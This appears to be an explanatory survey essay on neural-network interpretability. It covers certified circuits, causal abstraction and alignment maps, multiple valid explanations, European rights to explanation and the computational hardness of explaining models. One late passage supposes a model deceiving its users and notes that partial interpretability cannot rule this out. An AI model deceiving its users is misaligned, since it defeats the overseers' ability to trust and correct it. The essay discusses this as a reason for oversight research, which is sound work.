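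For the GPT-2 autoencoder in layer 1, Ladner and Althoff proved a typical gap below 1, about as large as the changes that the paraphrases caused in the model's own hidden states. The gap grew so much in later layers that they doubt the features there allow meaningful interpretation. The gap was generally larger for transcoders, which imitate a computation instead of copying their input. Loose bounds don't fully explain the growth, because the largest gaps they found by trying individual vectors also grew.

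Part of the gap comes from how people train these networks. Ladner and Althoff retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2, adding a penalty on the size of the set of possible errors. This verification-aware training cut the proven bound by about 90% and the average number of active features from 74 to 14, but reconstruction of the original sentences got slightly worse.

Their abstract describes the result as an interpretation that safety auditors can act on, which seems too strong. The median bound after retraining was still about 50, and only two or three of the 20 leading features provably stayed in the top 20 throughout the box. Ladner and Althoff attribute the instability partly to the language model, which changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the mildest paraphrases. In those cases a faithful explanation should change too, and a stable list of features would suggest that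 the replacement network had missed something.

### Circuits with guarantees

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use similar software to certify circuits made of a network's own parts, so they don't need a replacement network. A circuit is a subset of the parts that is supposed to produce some behaviour by itself. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing all the other parts at constant values and checking whether the output stays the same on a sample of inputs. Hadad et al. found that extremely small changes to the input can break circuits that pass this test.

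Its first guarantee covers a continuous region Z of inputs. If G is the whole network, C the circuit and α the fixed values of the other parts, then

‖f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

To prove this, the method joins a copy of the circuit to the full network, feeds both the same input, and uses a verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. A second guarantee applies when the input is fixed and the parts outside the circuit take any values they could have for inputs in Z. This answers the objection that a circuit may work only for one arbitrary choice of constants.

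Hadad and colleagues tested image models that are standard in verification research, not language models. Ladner and Althoff, who work on language models, can so far verify single layers but not a whole model. Exact verification is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case, so software for large networks computes valid but loose bounds instead.

A circuit can also be proved to contain nothing superfluous. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that combines the outputs of six parts by "exclusive or" (⊕), which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The parts compute x₂, x₁, x₁ again, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ again, and x₂ ⊕ x₂. Everything but x₂ cancels out, so the network always outputs x₂. The first part alone is a faithful circuit. So are the second and fourth parts together, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, and removing either one makes the output wrong for some inputs.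 Both circuits give the right output for every input and contain nothing unnecessary, yet they have no part in common.

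## Is invertibility necessary or sufficient for explanation?

The six-part network that Hadad and colleagues use as an example isn't invertible, because its output is always x₂ and reveals nothing about x₁, but that doesn't make it hard to explain.

An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so the output 0 has three preimages: (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Someone who sees only the 0 can't tell which inputs produced it. But the rule fully describes the gate's behavior, and someone who knows the inputs were (1, 0) can explain this 0 by pointing to the second input.

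A short decision tree can also be explained without being invertible. Suppose a bank refuses a loan if the applicant earns less than £30,000, and otherwise refuses it if the applicant's debts exceed £10,000. The output "refused" has an enormous number of preimages. The bank can still give a customer who earns £25,000 a complete explanation by saying that their income was below £30,000. This explanation is good partly because it leaves out the customer's debts, which made no difference.

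Part of a network can even get its meaning from discarding information. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe a small ReLU network for a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought: deciding whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Two units, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), compare the first pair. Both are 0 if the inputs are equal, and one is positive if they aren't. Two zeros can stand for "the same" because they don't reveal whether the inputs were both 0 or both 1. If the units had preserved both inputs, a later step would still have to compare them.

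Saba could reply that people can keep a readable record of a gate's inputs and of the path through a tree. His 2023 papers already accept a symbolic record as an alternative to invertibility. This reply gives up invertibility as a requirement, because writing down a gate's inputs does not make the gate invertible. Operators can also record everything a neural network computes, so the remaining difference is that people cannot read the network's record, which is the claim that a network's parts lack meaning.

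### Invertible by design

If invertibility were sufficient for explanation, engineers could make networks explainable by building them from invertible parts. Such parts exist. One common design splits its input into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and computes

y₁ = x₂ + F(x₁)

y₂ = x₁

To invert the block, one reads x₁ from y₂, recomputes F(x₁) and subtracts it from y₁. If F squares its input, (3, 5) becomes (14, 3), and inverting gives x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 14 − 9 = 5. The block is injective even though squaring isn't injective over all numbers, because the block passes x₁ on unchanged and inverting it never requires inverting F.

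Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks*, built a 110-layer image classifier around blocks like this. They recovered the original images from the last block's output with an error of around 10⁻⁶, although the final step, which reduces the features to one score per class, loses information. Recovering the images doesn't show how the network distinguishes cats from dogs. The block would be just as invertible if F were a network with millions of weights that nobody understood.

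### Where invertibility helps

Zhuang and colleagues didn't claim that inversion alone explained their classifiers. They used it as a tool. Since the last layer is linear, one can calculate exactly where it is undecided between classes i and j:

⟨t, wᵢ⟩ + bᵢ = ⟨t, wⱼ⟩ + bⱼ

Here t is the vector that the last invertible block produces, and wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and bias for class i. The method takes the vector for an image, finds the closest point on this boundary, and runs the blocks backwards to turn that point into an image. The left half of a handwritten 8 faded as it approached the boundary with 3, and a 7 gained a line at the bottom as it approached the boundary with 2.

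These are counterfactual explanations of the kind Browne and Swift discuss, and in these examples people can recognise what changed. On artificial data where only three of ten input features mattered, a score based on the same boundary also identified the right three. But the demonstrations are small, and they show what would have changed the answer without showing how the blocks compute their features.

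*Bort* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) defines explainability as invertibility plus comprehensibility, which requires a unit's weights to be proportional to a meaningful pattern. Under this definition, invertibility is necessary but not sufficient, so an AND gate wouldn't count as explainable because it isn't invertible.

Their training method adds a penalty for each layer's weight matrix W:

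λ‖WᵀW − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix. If the penalty is 0, multiplying by Wᵀ exactly undoes multiplying by W, so one can recover a layer's inputs from its weighted sums. This doesn't restore what ReLU removes afterwards, but in practice the networks reconstructed their inputs much more accurately than ordinary ones. Maps of the pixels that mattered most for a result also improved in most tests. Accuracy rose as well, from 79% to 89% for a small network on handwritten digits and from 76.6% to 77.6% for a larger one, ResNet50, on a standard collection of photographs.

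The case for comprehensibility is weaker. Zhang and colleagues show that if the weights are bounded, a unit responds most strongly to inputs that resemble its weights. But those inputs aren't necessarily meaningful, especially in later layers.

*Improving Compositionality of Neural Networks by Decoding Representations to Inputs* (Wu, Goodman and Ermon, 2021) starts from the same contrast between neural networks and traceable software that Saba relies on. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier together with a second network that turns each layer's activations back into an image. In one case, the classifier wrongly labeled a man as not wearing a hat, and the hat gradually disappears across the images decoded from successive layers. Feeding decoded images back into the classifier also gave a measure of uncertainty. On handwritten digits, this reduced the mismatch between the classifier's confidence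 and its accuracy by about 70% without lowering accuracy.

The example with the hat is informative because the reconstruction is imperfect. If every layer had been perfectly invertible, an ideal decoder would have returned the hat every time, and nobody could have seen where the classifier went wrong. (The second network may also have dropped the hat by mistake.)

### Matching a network to an algorithm

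Suppose a researcher suspects that a network solves the task with two pairs in three steps. It compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and checks whether the two results agree. The theory of causal abstraction defines what it takes for this to be true. The algorithm A is a causal abstraction of the network N if

τ(Run(Nᵢ)) = Run(A_ω(i))

for every change i under consideration. Here Nᵢ is the network after the change, ω(i) is the corresponding change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. In other words, it makes no difference whether one changes the network and then translates, or translates and then changes the algorithm.

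Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, save the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds the result of a step, and insert it while the network processes a second input. Suppose the items in each pair match in the second input, but the items in the first pair of the first input did not. Replacing the algorithm's first comparison with the result from the first input gives it one match and one mismatch, so it outputs "no", and the network should too. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm.

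Researchers can define the part to swap with an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's hidden state in new coordinates. They assign some of these coordinates to each step of the algorithm, swap the coordinates for a step, and then apply φ⁻¹ to get a hidden state again. The simplest alignment map leaves the hidden state unchanged, so each step has its own units. A linear map can rotate the axes, so that a step corresponds to directions. In distributed alignment search, researchers train the map to make the network agree with the algorithm after as many swaps as possible.

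But an alignment map can make a system appear to take steps that it doesn't take. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes two values, d₁ and d₂, from the four inputs. d₁ is 1 if the first pair matches. d₂ is the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four inputs at once and copies to the output. The circuit has no separate step for checking the second pair. Since the second pair matches exactly when d₁ equals d₂, an alignment map can replace d₂ with the result of comparing d₁ and d₂ without losing information.

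If both pairs match, d₁ and d₂ are both 1, and the new coordinates are (1, 1). Changing the first coordinate to 0 gives (0, 1), which φ⁻¹ maps to d₁ = 0 and d₂ = 0. The output changes from 1 to 0, as the three-step algorithm predicts. Although d₁ has no effect on the output, every swap works like this because φ⁻¹ writes the new answer directly into d₂.

### A match for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that one can do this very generally. With no restrictions on the alignment map, one can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task, so that every interchange intervention succeeds. Their Theorem 1 has five assumptions:

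| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Countable inputs | One can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as one can number all finite texts |
| Injectivity | In every layer, different inputs give different hidden states |
| Surjectivity | From every layer, each possible output is reachable from some hidden state |
| Matching order | The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer |
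| Correct answers | The network solves the task |

These are fairly mild for language models. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem supports the second. The third can fail in theory when the vocabulary is very large, but it seems to hold in practice.

The proof constructs the alignment map layer by layer. In a layer with two coordinates, for example, the map can pair the hidden state for input 1 with (1, 1), the state for input 2 with (2, 2), and so on, because different inputs have different hidden states. Each coordinate alone then identifies the input, and so determines the result of every step of any algorithm run on that input. Inserting the first coordinate of input 2 into the run on input 1 gives (2, 1), which no input produces, so the map can pair (2, 1) with any unused hidden state. It uses a state from which the network gives the algorithm's answer, and surjectivity guarantees that such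 a state exists. The network never has to carry out the algorithm's steps, because the map acts as a lookup table for the answers.

Losing information, which Saba regards as an obstacle to explanation, would help here. If a layer merged two inputs for which a step of an algorithm has different results, no map could recover that result from the layer, so researchers could rule out that it was there. They can't rule anything out this way if the layer preserves all information. A perfect match is therefore not evidence for an algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. It doesn't follow that injective networks are harder to understand, or that all algorithms describe them equally well. When a network loses no information, the hard part is determining which of the many possible decompositions it uses.

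### Perfect matches with untrained models

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether people could find such maps in practice. They built their nonlinear maps from invertible blocks like those of Zhuang and colleagues. The first experiments used a three-layer network with 16 units per layer, trained to compare two pairs. Accuracy for the three-step algorithm fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps but was close to perfect in every layer with nonlinear maps, so the apparent difference between layers depended on the choice of map. The most complex map achieved over 80% accuracy even in untrained networks.

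One algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step, stayed at around 50% accuracy with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that the information was there but the maps were too small to use it.

The second task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben met at the bar. Ben gave a mango to" with the right name, Anna. The proposed algorithm has one inner step, which determines whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only those with 160 million or more learn the task. Yet nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size.

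The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer nonlinear map gave a nearly perfect match throughout training, including before the first step. Linear maps approached a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. An untrained model can't, so the ability must have come from the map. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that linear maps show what a model really does, since these maps fail when there is nothing to find, but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they can learn part of the task too. The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps may miss information that a model stores in some other way,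 while unrestricted maps fit everything, and nobody has a principled rule for choosing something in between.

### Can new inputs settle it?

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the map in their proof is an extreme case of overfitting. Constructing it requires complete knowledge of the network and of every input, and nothing guarantees that a map learned from some inputs will work on others. In their experiments, the maps worked on new sentences, but accuracy was low when those sentences contained names that hadn't appeared in training. If a map captured how the model tracks names, its accuracy shouldn't depend on which names are used.

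Geiger and colleagues' reply centres on generalisation. They accept the theorem and compare it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who showed around 1990 that loose definitions of computation make it trivial for a physical system to run a program. They answer that a network may implement an algorithm, in a minimal sense, without the algorithm being a good explanation of it. A good explanation should predict what happens in new circumstances. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows that point up or down.

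They cite a 2025 study of language models by Jing Huang and colleagues as evidence that this works. The researchers used linear maps to locate steps in a model's computation, and those steps helped predict whether the model would handle variants of a task. For example, the model might have to judge whether a price lies between two numbers when the price is in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars, a case where a lookup table built for dollars would not help.

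This seems the right test, but it doesn't determine which maps to allow. Geiger and colleagues think linear maps make sense partly because later parts of a system can easily read linearly stored information. They knew of no step in a pretrained large language model that required a nonlinear map, although researchers had found one in a small network trained to repeat sequences. They expect the right restriction on maps to vary with the system and the task.

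Another approach is to restrict the hidden states that an intervention may create. The proof relies on states that no input produces, such as the one for (2, 1). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proposes training alignment maps to keep altered states close to natural ones. Some departures from natural states are harmless for finding out what the network computes overall but misleading about which steps it takes.

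### How many explanations does one network have?

Even without elaborate maps, a small network can have many explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or". The network was small enough for them to try every circuit, and they found 85 that gave the right output for every input in their test data. They then listed the logic gates that the units in each circuit could be computing, and found 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

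They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of units that matched each algorithm's steps. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for both algorithms. In this search, the maps only sorted activations into zeros and ones.

These numbers partly reflect how easy the test is. "Exclusive or" has four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so a circuit has to get very little right to pass. Two circuits also count as different if they differ by a single connection. But the problem got worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. Preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

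However, when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. A language model uses the same units for a vast number of tasks, which might narrow the explanations considerably, but nobody has shown that it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, warns that relying on one unstable result can lead to unjustified confidence in a model's safety. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), the follow-up found that circuits in transformers changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts that defined a behaviour.

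Whether this matters depends partly on what people want from an explanation. A perfect match is easy to get, because any circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes. Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if they all help people predict and control the model. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for instance, describe the world differently but make the same predictions. A network may also really have more than one way of reaching an answer, in which case a complete explanation includes them all.

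But the comparison with physics works only if the rival explanations make the same predictions about what the model will do. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested this for circuits obtained through different but equally defensible analysis choices, and found that they were not functionally interchangeable.

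## What does explainability require of a model, and what else might stand in the way?

Suppose a bank decides on loans with a small network. The inputs are an applicant's income x₁ and debts x₂, both in thousands of euros, and the network computes

score = x₁ − 2 · ReLU(x₂ − 10)

The bank lends if the score is at least 30. Ann earns €32,000 and owes €12,000, so her score is 32 − 4 = 28, and the bank turns her down.

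This network isn't invertible. Someone who earns €28,000 and owes nothing also scores 28, and so does someone who earns €38,000 and owes €15,000. Whether the bank can still explain its decision depends on what counts as an explanation.

### Five accounts of explanation

| Account | Why did Ann not get the loan? | What the answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal (Saba) | Her income and debts, worked out from the score of 28 | An invertible network |
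| Counterfactual (Wachter and colleagues) | With €1,000 less debt, she would have got it | Running the network on changed inputs |
| Contrastive and selective (Miller) | Ben earns the same but owes only €9,000, and he got a loan | Finding the difference that matters to Ann |
| Interventionist (Woodward) | Above €10,000, each further €1,000 of debt costs 2 points; below that, debt makes no difference | Changing one quantity at a time |
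| Mechanistic (Craver) | One unit computes how far debts exceed €10,000, and the output subtracts twice that from income | Finding the parts and what they do |

The bank can't give the answer that requires reversal, but it can give the other four because it has Ann's application and can run the network as often as it likes.

A counterfactual explanation doesn't require anyone to understand how the network works inside. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, point out that people usually know only what a black-box model's inputs and outputs mean, so most methods explain such models in those terms. They also warn against confusing the causal structure of a model with that of the world. If Ann takes a second job to raise her income, she may also change other things that a more realistic model would use, such as how long she has been with her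 employer.

In 2019, the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed research from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and a good explainer takes into account what the listener already knows. People also expect to hear one or two causes instead of all of them, so on this account explaining something involves leaving things out.

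The philosopher James Woodward holds that an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if someone had intervened to change its causes. The ReLU in the bank's network is non-invertible because it gives debts of €4,000 and €9,000 the same output. But this fact is part of the explanation, which shows Ann that she would gain nothing by reducing her debts below €10,000.

Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, holds that explaining a system means describing its parts, what they do and how they are organised. Researchers can test such a description by changing a part. For example, if they set the debt unit's activation to 0, Ann's score rises to 32 and the bank lends. Of the five accounts, this is the most demanding for a language model, because researchers have to find parts they can describe. Saba's claim that a network's parts lack meaning is based on this difficulty.

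### What European law requires

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes a case much like Ann's. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

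The judgment, available in full on the legal database BAILII, gives her a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company can't refuse to explain because its system is complex. If it wants to protect a trade secret, it has to show the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

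The court also suggested that it could be enough to give the customer a counterfactual explanation, which tells her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Saba asks for a complete account of every step in terms of the original inputs, which would probably fail the court's test even if someone could produce it.

The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the same court held in 2023 that a credit score counts as such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

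The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation, in addition to the one Ann can already use under the GDPR. Article 86 of the Act covers decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems, a category that includes most credit scoring of individuals, and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that a law amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment postpones sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its own date seems to stand. However, the postponed sections include the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear whether Ann could use Article 86 before December 2027.

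### Five criteria for a good explanation

These accounts suggest five criteria. Under the court's phrase "actually applied", an explanation must be faithful, and Miller's findings imply that it must be intelligible. Craver's account adds that it should be complete, at least for the question asked, and Woodward's adds that it should correctly predict the effects of interventions. It should also be stable, because Ann would have reason to distrust an explanation that changed when the bank ran its explanation software again.

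The survey by Barez and colleagues proposes five dimensions for evaluating research on the insides of models, and they match these criteria fairly closely.

| Criterion | Dimension in the survey | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Attribution faithfulness | Correlation between a part's importance score and the effect of changing it |
| Completeness | Completeness | Share of a behaviour's cases in which the identified parts have a clear effect |
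| Intelligibility | Human interpretability | How much better people predict the model with the explanation than without it |
| Stability | Stability | Agreement between random seeds, settings or paraphrases |
| Prediction of interventions | Causal validity | Necessity, sufficiency and specificity |

Neither list includes invertibility. The closest measure in the survey is how much of a hidden state's variation the identified features fail to reproduce, which concerns the features rather than whether the inputs can be recovered.

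Suppose a model chooses the right verb form in 90% of sentences, but in only 30% after researchers replace a circuit's activations with neutral values. The circuit's necessity is then 1 − 30/90, or 0.67. If they instead replace everything outside the circuit and the model still gets 72% right, the circuit's sufficiency is 72/90, or 0.8. Specificity is the share of the total damage that falls on this task. If disabling the circuit lowers accuracy by 60 points on verbs and by a total of 20 points on a set of control tasks, its specificity is 60/80, or 0.75.

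These scores can mislead. If two parts can each do the same job, removing either one changes nothing, so each gets a necessity score of 0. A model can't do anything without its token embeddings, so they would have a necessity score close to 1 for almost every behaviour without explaining any of them. The specificity score would reveal this. A set of parts can also do well on all three measures even if the researchers have misunderstood what the parts do. Predicting interventions is a stricter test because researchers must say in advance how the model's answer will change, as Lindsey and colleagues could when they swapped Texas for California.

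Barez and colleagues warn that people often show how understandable their explanations are without checking how faithful they are, which rewards persuasive explanations over true ones. They also acknowledge that any pass mark is somewhat arbitrary and that tests with people are slow and expensive.

The more complete an explanation is, the harder it tends to be to understand. One sentence can explain Ann's network both completely and intelligibly, but perhaps no explanation of a large model can do both, or perhaps one exists but nobody could find it. There are better arguments for either possibility than non-invertibility.

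### How hard is it to find the shortest explanation?

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how much computation it takes to answer questions like Ann's for models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. A sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values determine the output, whatever the other inputs are. In their example, a journal's software rejects a paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font size below 11 points, regardless of anything else in it. People can ignore more of the inputs when a sufficient reason is shorter.

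With 30 inputs there are about a billion possible sets. To check just one set of ten by brute force, one has to try about a million combinations of the other 20 inputs. Cleverer methods exist for some kinds of model:

| Question | Decision tree | Single linear unit | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would alter the output? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
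| What is the shortest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing inputs give "yes"? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Fast" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For an NP-complete problem, one can check a proposed solution fast, but nobody knows a method that finds one fast in every case. For a coNP-complete problem, one can check a counterexample fast. In a #P problem, the task is to count the solutions to an NP problem. As far as anyone knows, Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would remain hard even for a machine that could solve any NP problem in a single step.

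A shortest sufficient reason for a linear unit's output is easy to find because the inputs contribute separately, so one only has to sort them by weight. Suppose the unit outputs "yes" if the inputs that are on have a total weight of at least 6. The weights are 5, 3, 1 and 1, and all four inputs are on. No single input guarantees a "yes", but the two heaviest contribute 8, so together they are a shortest sufficient reason.

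Neural networks can be hard to explain because they can imitate any logic circuit. ReLU(1 − x) computes "not", and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes "and". Someone can therefore build a network that encodes a difficult logic puzzle, and explaining its output is then as hard as solving the puzzle.

The difficulty of finding a network's shortest explanation doesn't come from information loss. A linear unit with a yes-or-no output also gives many different inputs the same output, yet its shortest explanation is easy to find. Adding a copy of the input to a network's output would make the network invertible, but its decision would be just as hard to explain.

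Settling for a nearly shortest reason doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that for ReLU networks with n inputs, it is still Σ₂ᵖ-hard to find a reason guaranteed to be at most about √n times as long as the shortest. With 10,000 inputs, that is about 100 times as long. The paper instead trains networks to give a short sufficient reason along with each answer.

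All these results concern the worst case, which Barceló and colleagues name as a limitation. A trained network need not contain a problem designed to be hard. The results also concern the shortest explanation, which neither Miller's account nor the court's requires. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is already NP-complete for decision trees, the standard example of a model that people can explain, so this kind of computational hardness doesn't make a model unexplainable.

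A simple method finds reasonably short explanations. It starts with all the inputs and goes through them one at a time, dropping each one if verification software can prove that the remaining inputs still guarantee the decision. This takes one proof per input. The result can't be shortened by removing more inputs, but testing them in a different order might have produced a shorter explanation.

Explainability also depends on the model's structure. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) starts from additive networks, which apply a separate small network to each input and add up the results. Suppose the score is 5 above the threshold, and four inputs could lower it by at most 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first two could lower it by at most 3 together, so they can't change the decision if the other two are held fixed. Any three inputs could lower it by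 6 or more, so the shortest sufficient reason, meaning the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision when held fixed, contains two inputs. The number of proofs needed to find it grows only in proportion to the number of inputs.

Refaeli and colleagues prove that the full Σ₂ᵖ-hardness returns once the small networks can each read several inputs, even if that number has a fixed limit. Interactions between inputs therefore make this problem hard, as they do when people try to divide the credit for an output. The problem stays manageable if the model has few, barely overlapping interactions, or if we ask for a stricter kind of explanation. Suppose two small networks share an input, and its value determines which one outputs −2 and which outputs 3, so the total is always 1. The stricter standard assumes the worst output for each, −2 and −2, although no single value of the shared input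 produces both. It therefore rejects some valid explanations, but it lets software analyse each small network separately. Across nine benchmarks, the resulting explanations were much shorter than those of the one-at-a-time method, and the models were considerably more accurate than purely additive ones.

Similar results hold for circuits inside networks. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, found that many versions of the search for circuits are infeasible in the worst case, even approximately, while some more modest versions are feasible. Hadad and colleagues use one of the modest versions. An empty circuit fails to reproduce the network's behaviour and the full network succeeds, so if one adds the parts one at a time in a fixed order, one of them must turn failure into success. A binary search finds such a part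 in about ten checks for a network with 1,000 parts. The resulting circuit has at least one essential part, but it may also contain superfluous ones. Finding a circuit in which every part is essential can take up to about a million checks with their method.

Hardness is a more serious problem for people who need guarantees. Anyone can run the network once to confirm that Ann would have got her loan with €1,000 less debt. But an auditor who wants to prove that no possible prompt will make a model write malware has to rule out every exception, which may take impractically long in the worst case.

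### Can readable rules capture what makes a model valuable?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues by contradiction. If people could fully explain a language model, they would have a set of readable rules that describes its behaviour on every input. Those rules would amount to an expert system, the dominant kind of AI program in the 1980s, which engineers built by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems are far weaker than language models. Cheng concludes that readable rules can't cover everything a language model does, and that the part they miss is what makes it valuable.

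The argument depends on an ambiguity in "expert system", which can mean either the rules people managed to write by hand or any possible set of readable rules. The hand-written rules were weaker than language models, but a set of rules that matched a language model on every input would, by definition, be just as capable. The failure of the older systems therefore can't show that no such set exists.

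Cheng also argues that it might not exist because language, logic and formulas are discrete, whereas a model's billions of parameters all influence one another continuously, so a description could only approximate the model. Cheng compares the difficulty to that of Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*, who can't put his skill into words and whose every cut depends on the blade, the joint and the force of the previous cut.

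However, continuous mutual influence doesn't by itself prevent explanation. The planets all pull on one another continuously, and Newton described how in a few lines. Language models also run on digital computers with finite precision, so the weights and code are already an exact discrete description, though one far too long for anyone to read.

That leaves the length of an explanation as the obstacle. Cheng cites a 2025 theorem that any explanation much simpler than the model must be wrong for some inputs. This is nearly true by definition if the model can't be compressed much, because a much shorter description of the same behaviour would be a compression. But the theorem rules out only short explanations that are never wrong. It leaves open whether a short explanation fails on one input in a billion or on half of them. An explanation that fails in some cases can still be useful, as when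 engineers use Newton's laws to explain why bridges stand, even though those laws fail at very high speeds.

People can test an AI system's explanation of a model without understanding how the system produced it. If the explanation is that a certain feature made the model answer "Austin", researchers can change the feature and see whether the answer changes as predicted. This answers Cheng's objection that somebody would then have to explain the explaining system, and so on forever. Cheng also cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem against models that explain themselves, but that theorem is about which statements a formal system can prove. It doesn't show that a model can't accurately describe how it computed a particular answer.

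Cheng accepts much of this. The paper's argument concerns complete explanation, and Cheng grants that partial, approximate work on features and circuits has scientific value and can reduce the most dangerous blind spots.

### Are models simply too big?

Reading the weights of Llama-3.1-8B at one per second would take more than 250 years. Even if every weight had a clear meaning, nobody could keep the whole model in mind, and the largest models are much bigger.

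*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) also identifies size and interaction as the main difficulty. It describes the challenge as "not *opacity*, but *complexity*", since researchers can record every weight, activation and training example. It argues that a useful theory leaves out most of this detail, just as physicists explain the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Simple laws already predict how a network's average error falls as it gets larger or trains on more data.

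This works for gases because the molecules are interchangeable, but much of the information in a language model isn't. Nobody can derive the capital of Texas from the capitals of the other states, so a complete summary of what a model has learned about capitals couldn't be much shorter than a list. A theory of average behaviour also wouldn't explain why a model turned Ann down. Simon and colleagues don't expect it to. They want their theory to be the physics of deep learning and see research on features and circuits as its biology.

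For single outputs, the better reply is that most of a model is irrelevant to any given one. When Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, what it had learned about chemistry made no difference. Only a tiny fraction of a transcoder's features are active on any one token. An explanation of one answer therefore needn't grow with everything the model has learned, though these short explanations currently omit a good deal.

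### Complete or useful understanding

Barez and colleagues distinguish an ambitious approach, which aims to understand a model's mechanisms completely, from a pragmatic one, which judges methods by how well they perform on concrete safety tasks. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious approach in late 2025. Around the same time, Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for the pragmatic one, after being disappointed by progress toward completely reverse-engineering models. Saba asks for an account of every step, which requires complete understanding. Cheng thinks complete understanding is impossible but partial understanding is worthwhile.

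The arguments from hardness, incompressibility and size count against the ambitious aim much more than against the pragmatic one. The ambitious aim still has value, because a partial explanation can reveal that a model is deceiving its users but can't establish that it never will. The cause might be in the part that nobody has explained. Ann doesn't need that assurance about the bank's network, but someone deciding whether to put a powerful model in charge of other computer systems might need it.

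### Models built to be explained

Engineers can also build models that are easier to explain. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for decisions about bail, loans or hiring, people should use models whose structure already means something to them, rather than explain a black box afterwards. Tull and colleagues report her view that such models can often perform just as well. They add that a diagram of a model's parts isn't enough to explain it. One can draw a transformer as boxes and wires, but its attention heads, unlike the branches of a decision tree, don't come with meanings.

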